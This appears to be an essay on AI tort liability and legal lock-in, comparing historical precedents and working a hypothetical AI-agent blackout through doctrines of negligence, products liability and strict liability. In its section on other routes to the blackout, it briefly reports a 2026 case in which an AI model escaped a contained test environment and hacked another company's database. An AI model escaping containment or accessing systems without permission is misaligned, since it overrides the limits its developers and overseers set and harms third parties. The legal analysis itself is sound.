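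Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, takes a position between the optimists and the believers in lock-in. Roe argues that very inefficient results die out, but that several tolerable ones could survive, and that early accidents partly determine which do. Applied to AI, this would mean that courts eventually drop a rule under which nobody ever pays, but whether the developer or the deployer pays could depend on which case came first.

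Niblett and colleagues tested the optimistic theory on the economic loss rule, which generally bars people from suing in tort for a purely financial loss. If a builder fits windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but can sue for furniture ruined by the water. The researchers read all 461 decisions they could find in which American state appeal courts applied the rule to construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. If the law was converging, courts should have made fewer exceptions over time, or at least fewer of the exceptions that most other states reject.

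For about twenty years, the rulings converged. Then exceptions became more common again, including the ones that most states reject, though no change in the construction industry explained it. The paper notes that it would have reported convergence if it had been written ten years earlier. Anyone who declares the law on AI settled after its first decade could make the same mistake.

The states also differed. New York's courts made exceptions in 16% of cases and California's in 53%. Neither economic growth, the way states choose their judges, nor the judges' politics explained the differences. This counts against the efficiency theory. It also counts against the idea that one early answer spreads across the country, because courts kept adopting exceptions that other courts had considered and refused. However, this evidence covers only one doctrine, chosen partly because lawyers disagree about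 its limits.

Even the US Supreme Court had a limited effect. In 1986 it endorsed the economic loss rule in *East River*, a shipping case that did not bind state courts. After that, state courts ruled against the plaintiff in 76% of decisions that cited *East River* and 63% of those that didn't. But judges who had already decided against the plaintiff may have cited it for its prestige, and judges cited it less as time passed. A better test would use courts that assign judges at random. If one court happened to draw a panel that favoured the rule and a similar court drew one that opposed it, researchers could compare how later judges ruled in each and attribute the difference to the precedent. Niblett and colleagues could not do this because they did not record who the judges were.

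A rule can be settled in one state while other states disagree with it. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held that an accountant who carelessly audits a company owes no duty to outsiders who lend it money because of the audit. New York still followed that rule when Niblett and colleagues wrote, but most other states had abandoned it.

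## Did early rulings on earlier technologies last?

Theories of precedent differ on whether a bad early rule survives, so it helps to look at real examples. In 2012 the law professor Kyle Graham published a study of how tort law first dealt with innovations such as cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. He observed that the first cases about an innovation may differ from later ones yet produce rules that last surprisingly long. Judges may also rely on analogies with older things that look similar, and these analogies tend to hold up poorly over time.

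Graham also noticed that people may bring few claims for years, because neither they nor their lawyers know whether they could win. This could make lock-in less likely, because courts have fewer chances to adopt a bad rule early, or more likely, because under the urn model each ruling counts for more.

Four episodes show how differently early liability rules can fare: a coach accident, a libel on an online bulletin board, aircraft that damaged property on the ground, and nuclear power, for which Congress wrote the rules before any large accident.

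### From a mail coach to a car wheel

In 1840 a mail coach broke down and threw off its driver, Winterbottom, leaving him lame for life. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Winterbottom worked for other contractors, who supplied the horses and drivers. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the Court of Exchequer, a senior English court, rejected Winterbottom's claim against Wright because the two had no contract with each other. Lawyers call a direct contractual link privity.

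Only Winterbottom was injured, but Wright's lawyer pointed to a train crash near Versailles that had killed at least 50 people about a month before the hearing. He warned that if Winterbottom could sue, every victim of that crash could sue whoever made the defective axle. Lord Abinger, the senior judge, feared "an infinity of actions". He accepted that Winterbottom might have nobody to sue, an outcome that the Munich court treated as a reason to hold Google responsible for its AI Overviews. Thinking about a large disaster made the judges less willing to help one injured man, whereas people who worry about early AI cases usually fear that judges will decide small disputes without thinking about large ones.

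Later courts applied the decision more widely than its facts required, using it to protect manufacturers from claims by anyone who had not bought directly from them. Cardozo (1916) pointed out in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* that Wright had not manufactured the coach. The court had also ruled only on the written claim, without hearing evidence.

American judges gradually weakened this protection with exceptions. In 1852 New York's highest court let the victim of a mislabelled poison sue the company that had labelled it. Later exceptions covered a badly built scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. Then Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer, and one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Cardozo, writing for the same court, held that a manufacturer must take care if its product would probably injure people when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer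 will use it. He thought precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel. Chief Judge Bartlett dissented, replying that MacPherson had been driving at eight miles an hour, and that at that speed a weak wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage.

The privity rule had lasted 74 years before MacPherson, and it did not disappear at once. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, finds that New York's mid-level appeal courts took about thirty years to apply MacPherson fully, while many courts elsewhere accepted it faster. Cardozo may have contributed to the delay by presenting a major change as a routine application of earlier cases. New York's experience suggests that even a ruling by a state's highest court can take effect much more slowly than the urn model implies.

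Massachusetts did not abandon the privity rule until 1946, and Mississippi kept it until 1966. Britain's rule changed in 1932, when the House of Lords decided *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, in which a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. Lord Macmillan drew on *MacPherson* in his opinion.

This episode fits the definition of lock-in quite well, because nearly every common-law court eventually preferred the other rule, which had been available from the start. In 1842 Winterbottom's lawyer argued that a badly built coach was "necessarily dangerous" and that a coachman would necessarily drive it, which is similar to Cardozo's later test.

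California later went beyond negligence. After a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress, she sued the bottling company. California's highest court ruled for her in 1944 under ordinary negligence rules, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if they had been careful. In 1963 he wrote the opinion that made this California law, ruling in favour of William Greenman, who was hit in the forehead by a piece of wood that flew out of his power tool. About 25 years later, Nolan and Ursin wrote that strict products liability "has swept the nation".

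A report on driverless vehicles from the National Academies Press traces this trend partly to the many badly made products of the 1940s and 1950s. Better quality control has made such defects rare, while claims about a product's design, once rare, have become common. The families suing over chatbots are therefore using a rule that judges developed for defects like exploding bottles.

### A libel, a hoax and Section 230

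In 1994 an anonymous user of the online service Prodigy accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million (Webb, *Prodigy To Appeal State Court Decision*). In May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (Ain, 1995) that Prodigy was the publisher of the message. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "board leaders" who could delete them, so the judge thought it had chosen to act as an editor. He agreed with an earlier federal ruling in favor of CompuServe, a rival that exercised almost no editorial control. Together, the two rulings meant that a service could reduce its legal risk by moderating less.

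Prodigy then tried to have Ain overturn his own ruling. RCFP, a press freedom group, reported that Prodigy expressed regret as part of a settlement, and that Stratton Oakmont agreed not to oppose the effort. Galanter calls this kind of attempt to shape precedent "playing for rules." Ain refused, but his refusal had little effect because Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996, partly to reverse his ruling. The trial court's ruling bound no other court and lasted less than nine months, but it helped produce a statute that is now thirty years old.

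Section 230 stops courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of its users' posts, but it doesn't mention distributors, such as bookshops, which are liable for a libel only if they know about it. Kenneth Zeran's case depended on whether AOL could still be liable as a distributor. In April 1995 somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that made light of the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Zeran's phone number. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

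In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Wilkinson wrote for the Fourth Circuit that Section 230 barred Zeran's claim even if AOL had known about the posts. He reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher. He also thought that if services became liable once somebody complained, they would delete whatever people complained about, and anyone could silence a critic just by complaining.

The Fourth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in only five states, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But 13 years after the ruling, Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010) reported in *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* that courts across the country had "consistently followed" it. They were lawyers at the firm that had represented AOL, but critics of the ruling agree with them on this point. Of the four episodes, this one best supports the second step of the lock-in claim, that later courts follow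 an early ruling even when they don't have to.

It is harder to say whether a better rule was available. Since 1998, companies have had to respond to complaints to qualify for the copyright safe harbour that helped Quizlet, so a rule of that kind can work. But it also produces some of the bogus complaints that Wilkinson predicted.

Courts have narrowed *Zeran* in recent years, mostly by ruling that it didn't apply to the case before them. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a car crash that killed their sons, blaming a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it was about Snap's design, not anybody's post. *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, by Davidson and Brito (2026), who represent plaintiffs, describes many similar rulings since. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026)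 reports that Massachusetts' highest court allowed claims that Meta had designed Instagram to be addictive. A New Mexico trial court took a similar view in August.

The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), about a ten-year-old who died attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* explains the reasoning behind such decisions. The Supreme Court has protected a platform's choices about what to display as the platform's own expression. Some judges now argue that Section 230 therefore does not cover those choices, because it covers only other people's information.

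In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) weakened Section 230's protection without changing whom it covers. A company that loses an early motion based on Section 230 can no longer appeal immediately as of right. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that they should eventually win under the statute. The judges also had to explain away several of their court's own earlier statements, and Masnick, in *Section 230 stories*, complains that they dismissed these as careless wording or passing remarks.

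The core of Zeran has survived all this. The Fourth Circuit itself narrowed it in 2022 but has since implicitly repudiated that decision, according to Eric Goldman's blog. In *Doe v. Meta* this year, Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit wrote that his court had "overread Section 230", and a colleague urged the full court to reconsider its precedents (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026). Three-judge panels normally can't overrule those precedents, so even judges who think the rule is wrong have to apply it. The Supreme Court could change the rule, but it declined to address Section 230 in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations.

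### Aircraft that fall on other people's property

Strict liability for damage from the air is older than the aeroplane. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd broke through the fences and trampled the plants. The balloon did about $15 of the $90 in damage, and the crowd did the rest. The court made the balloonist pay for all of it, whether or not he had been careless, because he should have expected his descent to draw a crowd.

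Lawmakers took a similar approach to aeroplanes. A model state law of 1922 made aircraft owners liable without fault for damage on the ground, and about twenty American states adopted it. In 1938 the American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts classed flying as "ultrahazardous", which meant that people who flew were liable for the harm they caused even if they had been careful.

Flying then became safer and much more common. Most of the states that had adopted the model law later dropped its strict rule, and courts increasingly required proof of negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane had crash-landed in Seattle and damaged a garage roof. Washington's supreme court noted that most states had moved to negligence, and it adopted the same rule, although the Institute's second Restatement still recommended strict liability.

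The usual American test for strict liability helps explain this change. Shavell (2024), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that courts generally impose strict liability only if an activity is both dangerous and uncommon. He thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake, because it exempts dangerous activities such as hunting and transmitting natural gas just because they are widespread. Under this test, strict liability for aircraft would probably end if flying became common. A court that imposed strict liability for AI agents mainly because they were new could expect defendants to argue within a few years that the agents had become common too.

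Britain made aircraft owners strictly liable for ground damage by statute in 1920 and has kept the rule ever since. It is not obvious why Parliament kept the rule when most American states gave it up, but Britain's experience suggests that the growth of air travel did not make it unworkable.

The largest American case of damage on the ground by aircraft was the attack of 11 September 2001, and the $90 judgment against Guille had little effect on its outcome. Within two weeks, Congress had limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a compensation fund for victims. People on the ground who sued instead of claiming from the fund relied on negligence. In 2003 a federal trial judge, Alvin Hellerstein, held that the airlines and airport security companies owed them a duty of care, despite the hijackers' crimes.

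### Nuclear power before any disaster

By the mid-1950s, American power companies and reactor makers were reluctant to build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous claims. Insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. A government study published in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

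That September, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million in insurance, and the Act capped everyone's combined liability at the sum, $560 million. This was 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case.

The Act also gives an injured neighbour less reason to care whether a court blames the operator or the company that supplied the reactor, because its financial protection covers both, along with anyone else who might be liable for the accident.

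Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act's nuclear liability scheme to last ten years, until insurers had enough experience to take over. It has renewed the Act repeatedly, and the latest renewal, in 2024, runs through 2065. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's liability cap in 1978. The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost the insurers about $71 million, far below the cap.

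The details have changed a good deal. In 1966 Congress arranged for nuclear companies to give up most of their defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. From 1975 it moved the cost from taxpayers to the industry by requiring every reactor owner to contribute after an accident at any reactor. By 2024 these contributions had raised the liability cap to about $16 billion.

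Price-Anderson is weak evidence about lawsuits because Congress created it, not a court. It shows that legislators can write liability rules before a catastrophe, at least when the industry wants them to, and that temporary protection can last as long as an industry depends on it. But each time the scheme was due to expire, Congress had to review it and could improve the terms, whereas a judge's precedent has no expiry date.

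### Which rules lasted?

| Rule | Who made it | Who gained | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer can sue the supplier | Senior English court, 1842 | Manufacturers | 74 years in New York, 90 in Britain |
| A service that edits posts is their publisher | Trial judge, 1995 | People defamed online | Under nine months |
| A service is immune even after a complaint | Appeal court interpreting a statute, 1997 | Online services | 29 years so far |
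| Aircraft owners pay for ground damage without fault | Senior New York court, 1822; statutes from 1920 | People on the ground | Gone from most American states by 1987; still in force in Britain |
| Manufacturers pay for defective products without fault | California's highest court, 1963 | Injured people | 63 years so far |
| Nuclear liability has a cap | Congress, 1957 | Plant owners and suppliers | 69 years so far |

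A rule seems more likely to survive if it comes from a senior court, but the rule in the balloonist's case came from one and did not last. Statutes don't always last either. Section 230 and Price-Anderson have, but most of the American statutes on ground damage have not.

An industry's reliance on a rule may better explain whether the rule lasts. Online services grew up assuming they would not be liable for their users' posts, and power companies built reactors assuming Congress would limit their liability. Both had strong reasons to defend those rules, while airlines had no such reason to defend strict liability. If this pattern holds for AI, a ruling that shields developers will probably outlast one that holds them liable. But strict products liability is a large exception, because manufacturers have been subject to it for more than sixty years without persuading the courts to abandon it.

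These four episodes show that lock-in is possible and suggest how a rule gets locked in or avoids it, but they cannot show how often lock-in happens. All four are famous, and a ruling usually becomes famous by lasting a long time or by provoking a dramatic reversal. Few people remember *Mason v. West* (1900), which the National Academies Press report identifies as the first published decision in a tort suit over a car and which a higher court reversed the following year. A random sample would probably include many cases like that, so early rulings would look less durable.

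Over longer periods, new technology seems to change tort law more than preserve it. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that waves of technological change explain the most important transformations of American tort law. For example, he attributes the nineteenth-century shift from strict liability to negligence to locomotives and other powerful machines. This is evidence against early rulings becoming permanent. But the privity rule limited injured people's claims for two or three generations before courts abandoned it, and a bad rule about AI could do serious damage even if it lasted only until the first catastrophe.

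Disasters can also change the law. In *Fletcher v. Rylands*, in the 1860s, English judges held a mill's owners strictly liable after their reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Shugerman (2000), in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, argues that many American courts of the time adopted the rule, and connects this to burst reservoirs in the United States. The usual history is that American courts rejected the rule because they preferred to protect industry. The worst of the American floods was at Johnstown in 1889, when a dam failed and more than 2,200 people died. The change in the law came too late for Johnstown, where nobody won damages from the club that owned the dam.

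## Which early AI rulings would apply to a catastrophe?

Suppose an electricity utility hires a contractor to look after part of its network. The contractor rents an AI agent from a developer and tells it to "reduce strain on the northern lines before the cold spell". The agent switches off several lines in an order that overloads the others. Two million homes lose power, some for nine days, and 60 people die, mostly from the cold or because medical equipment stops working.

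The total loss is $20 billion. Deaths, injuries and damaged property account for $5 billion of it, with each death valued at $10 million. The other $15 billion is income that people and businesses lost because they had no electricity. The developer can pay at most $2 billion, and the contractor and its insurer can pay $100 million. For simplicity, assume that the utility's terms of service protect it from claims of ordinary carelessness, as such terms often do.

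### What the victims could claim

The economic loss rule, which is not specific to AI, reduces the victims' claims the most. It generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's supreme court applied it to a gas leak at Aliso Canyon that had driven thousands of households near Los Angeles from their homes for months. Local businesses lost customers, but the court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which of the many affected businesses deserved compensation.

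By the same reasoning, a restaurant in the blackout could claim for the meat that spoiled in its freezer but not for the dinners it couldn't serve. So claims for $15 billion of the $20 billion would probably fail before any judge considered who had acted.

The remaining victims have valid claims for $5 billion, and the two companies have $2.1 billion between them. If both companies are liable for the full amount, each victim receives 42 cents on the dollar, so a bereaved family with a $10 million claim gets $4.2 million. If only the contractor is liable, each victim receives two cents on the dollar, and the family gets $200,000. These figures ignore legal costs. The early AI rulings can therefore affect whether the family gets $200,000 or $4.2 million, but they cannot raise the payment above $4.2 million.

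### What each early answer would pay

In the cases about Quizlet's study tools and Perplexity's shopping agent, the judges decided that the user had acted with the help of a tool. In the blackout, the user is the contractor, and if only the contractor were liable, the family would get $200,000. But the family would also sue the developer for its own carelessness, for example in letting the agent operate switches without a person's approval. If a jury found the developer careless, the family could get the full $4.2 million, even though the contractor would count as the one who acted.

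The idea that the user, not the developer, is the one acting could still reduce what victims collect when the jury divides the blame. In some American states, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who shares the fault, but in others each defendant owes only its own share. If a jury in one of the latter states assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, the developer owes $1.5 billion, the contractor pays $100 million, and the family gets $3.2 million. If the developer's lawyers persuade the jury that an agent is the user's tool, and the developer's share falls to 10%, the family gets $1.2 million. This seems the most likely way for the early rulings on users to affect a catastrophe case, because no judge would have to apply copyright or hacking law to a power cut.

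Cox's intent test concerns liability for someone else's wrong, but the family accuses the developer itself of wrongdoing. Cox did not change direct liability, and Morrison Foerster expects even copyright owners to pay more attention to it after the ruling (*Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). If the intent test did apply to the family's claim, it would protect the developer completely, because no developer induces its customers to cause blackouts or tailors an agent to that purpose. The family could then recover only the contractor's $200,000.

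Suppose instead that the developer were at fault only after somebody had complained, which may turn out to be the rule for Google's false statements about Robby Starbuck. The developer would then owe nothing for the first blackout if nobody had reported a similar problem. Negligence law is stricter because it also covers dangers that the developer should have discovered. A rule that required a complaint or actual knowledge would give the developer a reason to test less. Ramakrishnan warns that tort law already has this effect to some extent, because victims can use a company's test records to help prove that it knew of a danger and caused the harm.

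Disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim, and software companies rely on them heavily. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, makers of physical products once used similar disclaimers, until courts stopped enforcing them during the shift to strict liability, but software disclaimers have survived. The contractor probably signed one. If it limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of, say, $2 million, the contractor can recover no more than that from the developer after paying the victims. But the people who froze never signed anything, so the disclaimer shouldn't prevent their families from suing. If the developer had specifically warned customers to keep a person in charge of the switches, a jury might assign more of the fault to the contractor.

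If a court called the agent a product, as Judge Conway did with parts of the Character.AI app, the family would have to prove a defect instead of carelessness. This would improve its chances of winning, but it could still receive at most $4.2 million because the developer would have no more money to pay. Suppose the family has a 50% chance of proving carelessness and a 70% chance of proving a defect, and would win against the contractor either way. Its expected payment would then rise from $2.2 million to $3 million if the court called the agent a product.

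The label may also confuse a jury. California's standard jury instruction on defective design mentions the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative design. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody designs a model's weights in the usual sense, since training finds them by trial and error. If the developer's mistake was to test the agent for two weeks instead of six months, the negligence instruction fits the complaint better, because it has jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

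### Other routes to the same blackout

The agent could have caused the same blackout without a contractor's vague instruction. A customer might have told it to attack the grid, or a thief might have stolen the model. The developer might have published the weights for anyone to download, or might have been using the agent itself. The table shows how each doctrine would treat the developer if a court is willing to apply it.

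| How the blackout happens | The user is the actor | Cox's intent test | Products liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor gives a broad instruction | Contractor liable, developer not | Developer not liable | Possible, if the agent is a defective product | Liable if careless |
| Customer orders an attack | Customer liable, developer not | Developer not liable | Doubtful, since the agent did what it was told | Possible, but the customer's crime may defeat the claim |
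| Thief uses stolen weights | Thief liable, developer not | Developer not liable | No, because nobody sold or distributed the model | Liable if it guarded the weights carelessly |
| Stranger uses openly released weights | Stranger liable, developer not | Developer not liable | Probably only if the release had a commercial purpose | Possible, but the model may be hard to identify |
| Developer uses the agent itself | Developer liable | Irrelevant, since no other wrongdoer is involved | No, because there was no sale | Liable if careless |

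Negligence is the only doctrine in the table that could make a careless developer liable whatever route led to the harm. This is the main reason Ramakrishnan thinks products liability can supplement negligence but not replace it. Products liability covers only sales and similar commercial distribution, which excludes many of the ways a dangerous model could get out. He mentions a real transfer in which OpenAI staff with armed guards carried a model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases. If an enemy had intercepted the briefcases and used the model to kill people, there would have been no products liability claim because there was no sale.

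Courts could broaden the definition of distribution to fill this gap, but everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for a defect. If publishing weights for free counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a small app on them could be strictly liable along with the company that trained the model.

A 2008 ruling by Florida's supreme court is a helpful precedent for cases involving stolen model weights. An anthrax letter killed the newspaper photo editor Robert Stevens in 2001, and his widow argued that the anthrax had come from a laboratory with poor security. The court held that an organisation that keeps such material owes a duty of care to people whom a thief might kill with it. A model that could disable a power grid seems similar enough to anthrax for the ruling to be persuasive, though other states need not follow it.

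With open release, the victims' main difficulty is more likely to be proving what caused the harm. A developer that offers its model through its own servers usually keeps logs that victims could use to show who attacked the grid and how. If the attacker downloaded the weights, the victims may never learn which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury could find that releasing the weights was itself careless.

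Perplexity argues that whoever gives an agent a command is the actor. That rule protects the developer when a customer gives the command, but works against the developer when it uses the agent itself. Ramakrishnan describes such a case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. If the model had damaged a power grid instead, OpenAI could not have argued that a customer was the actor.

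### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI with blasting rock or keeping a tiger, whose owner must pay for any injury it causes, however securely it was kept. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar argument and adds a comparison with handling nuclear waste, which stays dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises Weil's proposals, identifies two gaps in current law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

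Weil thinks a negligence claim depends on a precaution the defendant failed to take, and that sometimes there is none because nobody knows how to predict or prevent what a model does. The victim also has to show that the precaution would have made a difference. In the blackout, the family would need evidence that six months of testing would have revealed that the agent tended to switch lines off in a dangerous order.

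Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release a model at all. He quotes Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, who said in 1951 that if cricket on a certain ground created a substantial risk, nobody should play it there. He has found no suit in which a developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. A developer that did would practically invite punitive damages. He also notes that judges often relax the burden of proving causation once a victim has shown carelessness. In a 1998 case about an overdose of a prescription drug, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

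Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the facts of the blackout, because requiring a person's approval for each switch is an obvious precaution. Weil's point would be stronger if the developer had taken every known precaution and the agent had got around them.

The comparison with dynamite could also let the developer avoid liability, because the person who pays when rock hits a house is usually the blaster, not the company that made the dynamite. According to Ramakrishnan, courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on those who sell dangerous things. A judge who followed the precedents closely might treat the contractor as the blaster, and the family could again recover only $200,000. A legislature could avoid this by naming the developer as the liable party in a statute.

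Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability ignores benefits to other people. Suppose agents like this one prevent five blackouts for every one they cause. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the blackout it causes and receives nothing for the five it prevents, so it might refuse to let its agents work on a power grid even though they make the grid safer. Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the government subsidise such benefits directly. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because even a heavily subsidised developer would have reason to disable any particular ability that might lead to a lawsuit. The subsidy would have to reward specific abilities in specific circumstances, and few governments could manage that.

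### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability also works less well when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, which reduce the risk by different amounts. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows what the developer would expect to pay under each option if it were always liable but could never lose more than $5 billion.

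| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

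The comprehensive programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, the developer saves the most money with the basic programme, because others bear any loss above $5 billion.

Negligence can give developers a better incentive because a careful developer owes nothing. If courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, it costs the developer $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own numbers the incentive appears too small. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves at most $50 million in expected liability. If courts required it, a developer that cared only about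 money would choose the basic programme and accept the risk of being sued into bankruptcy.

Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes one of Weil's two remedies for this, which is to require developers to buy liability insurance, and more of it as their models' dangerous abilities increase. If the law had required $5 billion of cover in the blackout case, every victim with a valid claim could have received full compensation. That amount seems achievable, since the American nuclear industry's shared scheme provides about $16 billion. But Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, describes the possible harm as so large that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" it. If the harm is that large, the bill could deter developers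 but could not ensure that victims are paid.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to address risks that are too large to insure. Suppose the agent's flaw causes 50 minor outages for every great blackout. The blackout would cost $20 billion, but the developer could pay only $2 billion. To cover the remaining $18 billion, a court would add $360 million to the ordinary damages for each minor outage. The developer would either fix the flaw or go bankrupt after about six outages, probably before the blackout. Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund so that the victims of minor outages need not receive the full amount.

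American constitutional law makes this clever idea hard to carry out. If a minor outage did $5 million of damage, the punitive award would be 72 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It has let courts consider harm that could have happened but did not, and in 2007 it explained that such harm must be potential harm to the person suing. The owner of a shop that lost power for an afternoon could not easily collect for 60 deaths that might have happened elsewhere.

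### Ramakrishnan's two reforms

Ramakrishnan would make two changes to negligence rather than adopt strict liability. One is the malfunction rule, which would let a case reach a jury on proof that a model clearly misbehaved. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. A judge could identify a malfunction by checking whether the model's behaviour resembled a crime, fell short of the public's expectations of safety, or departed from the developer's own specifications. The agent in the blackout fails at least the public expectations test, because the public doesn't expect software that protects power lines to shut down the grid.

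Ramakrishnan's other proposed change would extend the developer's duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. It addresses what he calls the "remedial black hole". If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer out of her savings, she may have no claim against anyone, because she has lost only money, the developer did not intend to cheat her, and the agent is not a legal person.

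In the blackout, this change would probably not help the restaurants if the agent had only made a mistake, because a human engineer who made the same mistake would not have committed a crime. But a person who used a stolen password to get past a lock on the controls would have committed one, so if the agent had done that, the restaurants might be able to claim their lost income.

The restaurants' claims could then reduce what the bereaved families receive. If all $15 billion of lost income became recoverable, claims totaling $20 billion would have to be paid from the same $2.1 billion. Each claimant would receive 10.5 cents on the dollar, and a family's payment would fall from $4.2 million to $1.05 million. The reform makes sense for the cheated customer, but for a catastrophe it would need to come with compulsory insurance or a rule that claims for deaths and injuries be paid first.

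### How far have Taamneh and Cox spread?

Judges sometimes apply a rule about secondary liability from one field to another. *Twitter v. Taamneh* arose from a 2017 attack in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Victims' relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law for aiding the group by letting it use their platforms. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for the companies, relying on a 1983 case about a burglar who murdered a doctor and the partner who kept the accounts for his burglaries. The partner was liable because she had knowingly taken part in the business for several years, whereas the platforms had treated Islamic State like any other user.

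Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Court considered whether American gun makers had aided the drug cartels that used their guns. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which filed a brief for the gun makers, argued that *Taamneh* protected them. The Court relied on *Taamneh* and ruled unanimously for the gun makers.

Cox, the internet provider, also relied on Taamneh, as SCOTUS Oral Arguments' *Throwback* notes. But according to an unofficial online digest of the opinions, the justices disagreed about how to use it. The majority based its intent test on earlier copyright decisions. Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion relied on Taamneh and the gun case, and concluded that Cox did not know enough about particular infringers to have aided them. The majority's approach protects AI developers more, but it is easier to confine to copyright. Sotomayor's approach leaves more room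 for liability and, because it comes from general tort principles, would be easier to apply after a blackout.

Cox has already influenced a case outside copyright. On 4 June 2026, in *Hikma v. Amarin*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a drug company induces patent infringement only if it takes active steps to encourage it. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026), the decision builds on Cox. But the decision is weak evidence that Cox could spread to tort law, because the Court has treated secondary liability for copyright and patents in parallel for decades (Crouch, *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, 2026).

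Trade mark law is a better test, because the Supreme Court has said that it is not closely related to copyright. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Cox will probably spread there too, because secondary liability for both comes from the same common-law tradition and online platforms have the same difficulties policing their users for either kind of infringement. There is little evidence so far. In *Pepaj v. Barcode* (July 2026), a federal trial judge dismissed a trade mark claim against a landlord over a tenant's infringement. The judge remarked that the claim would fail under Cox but did not decide whether Cox applied.

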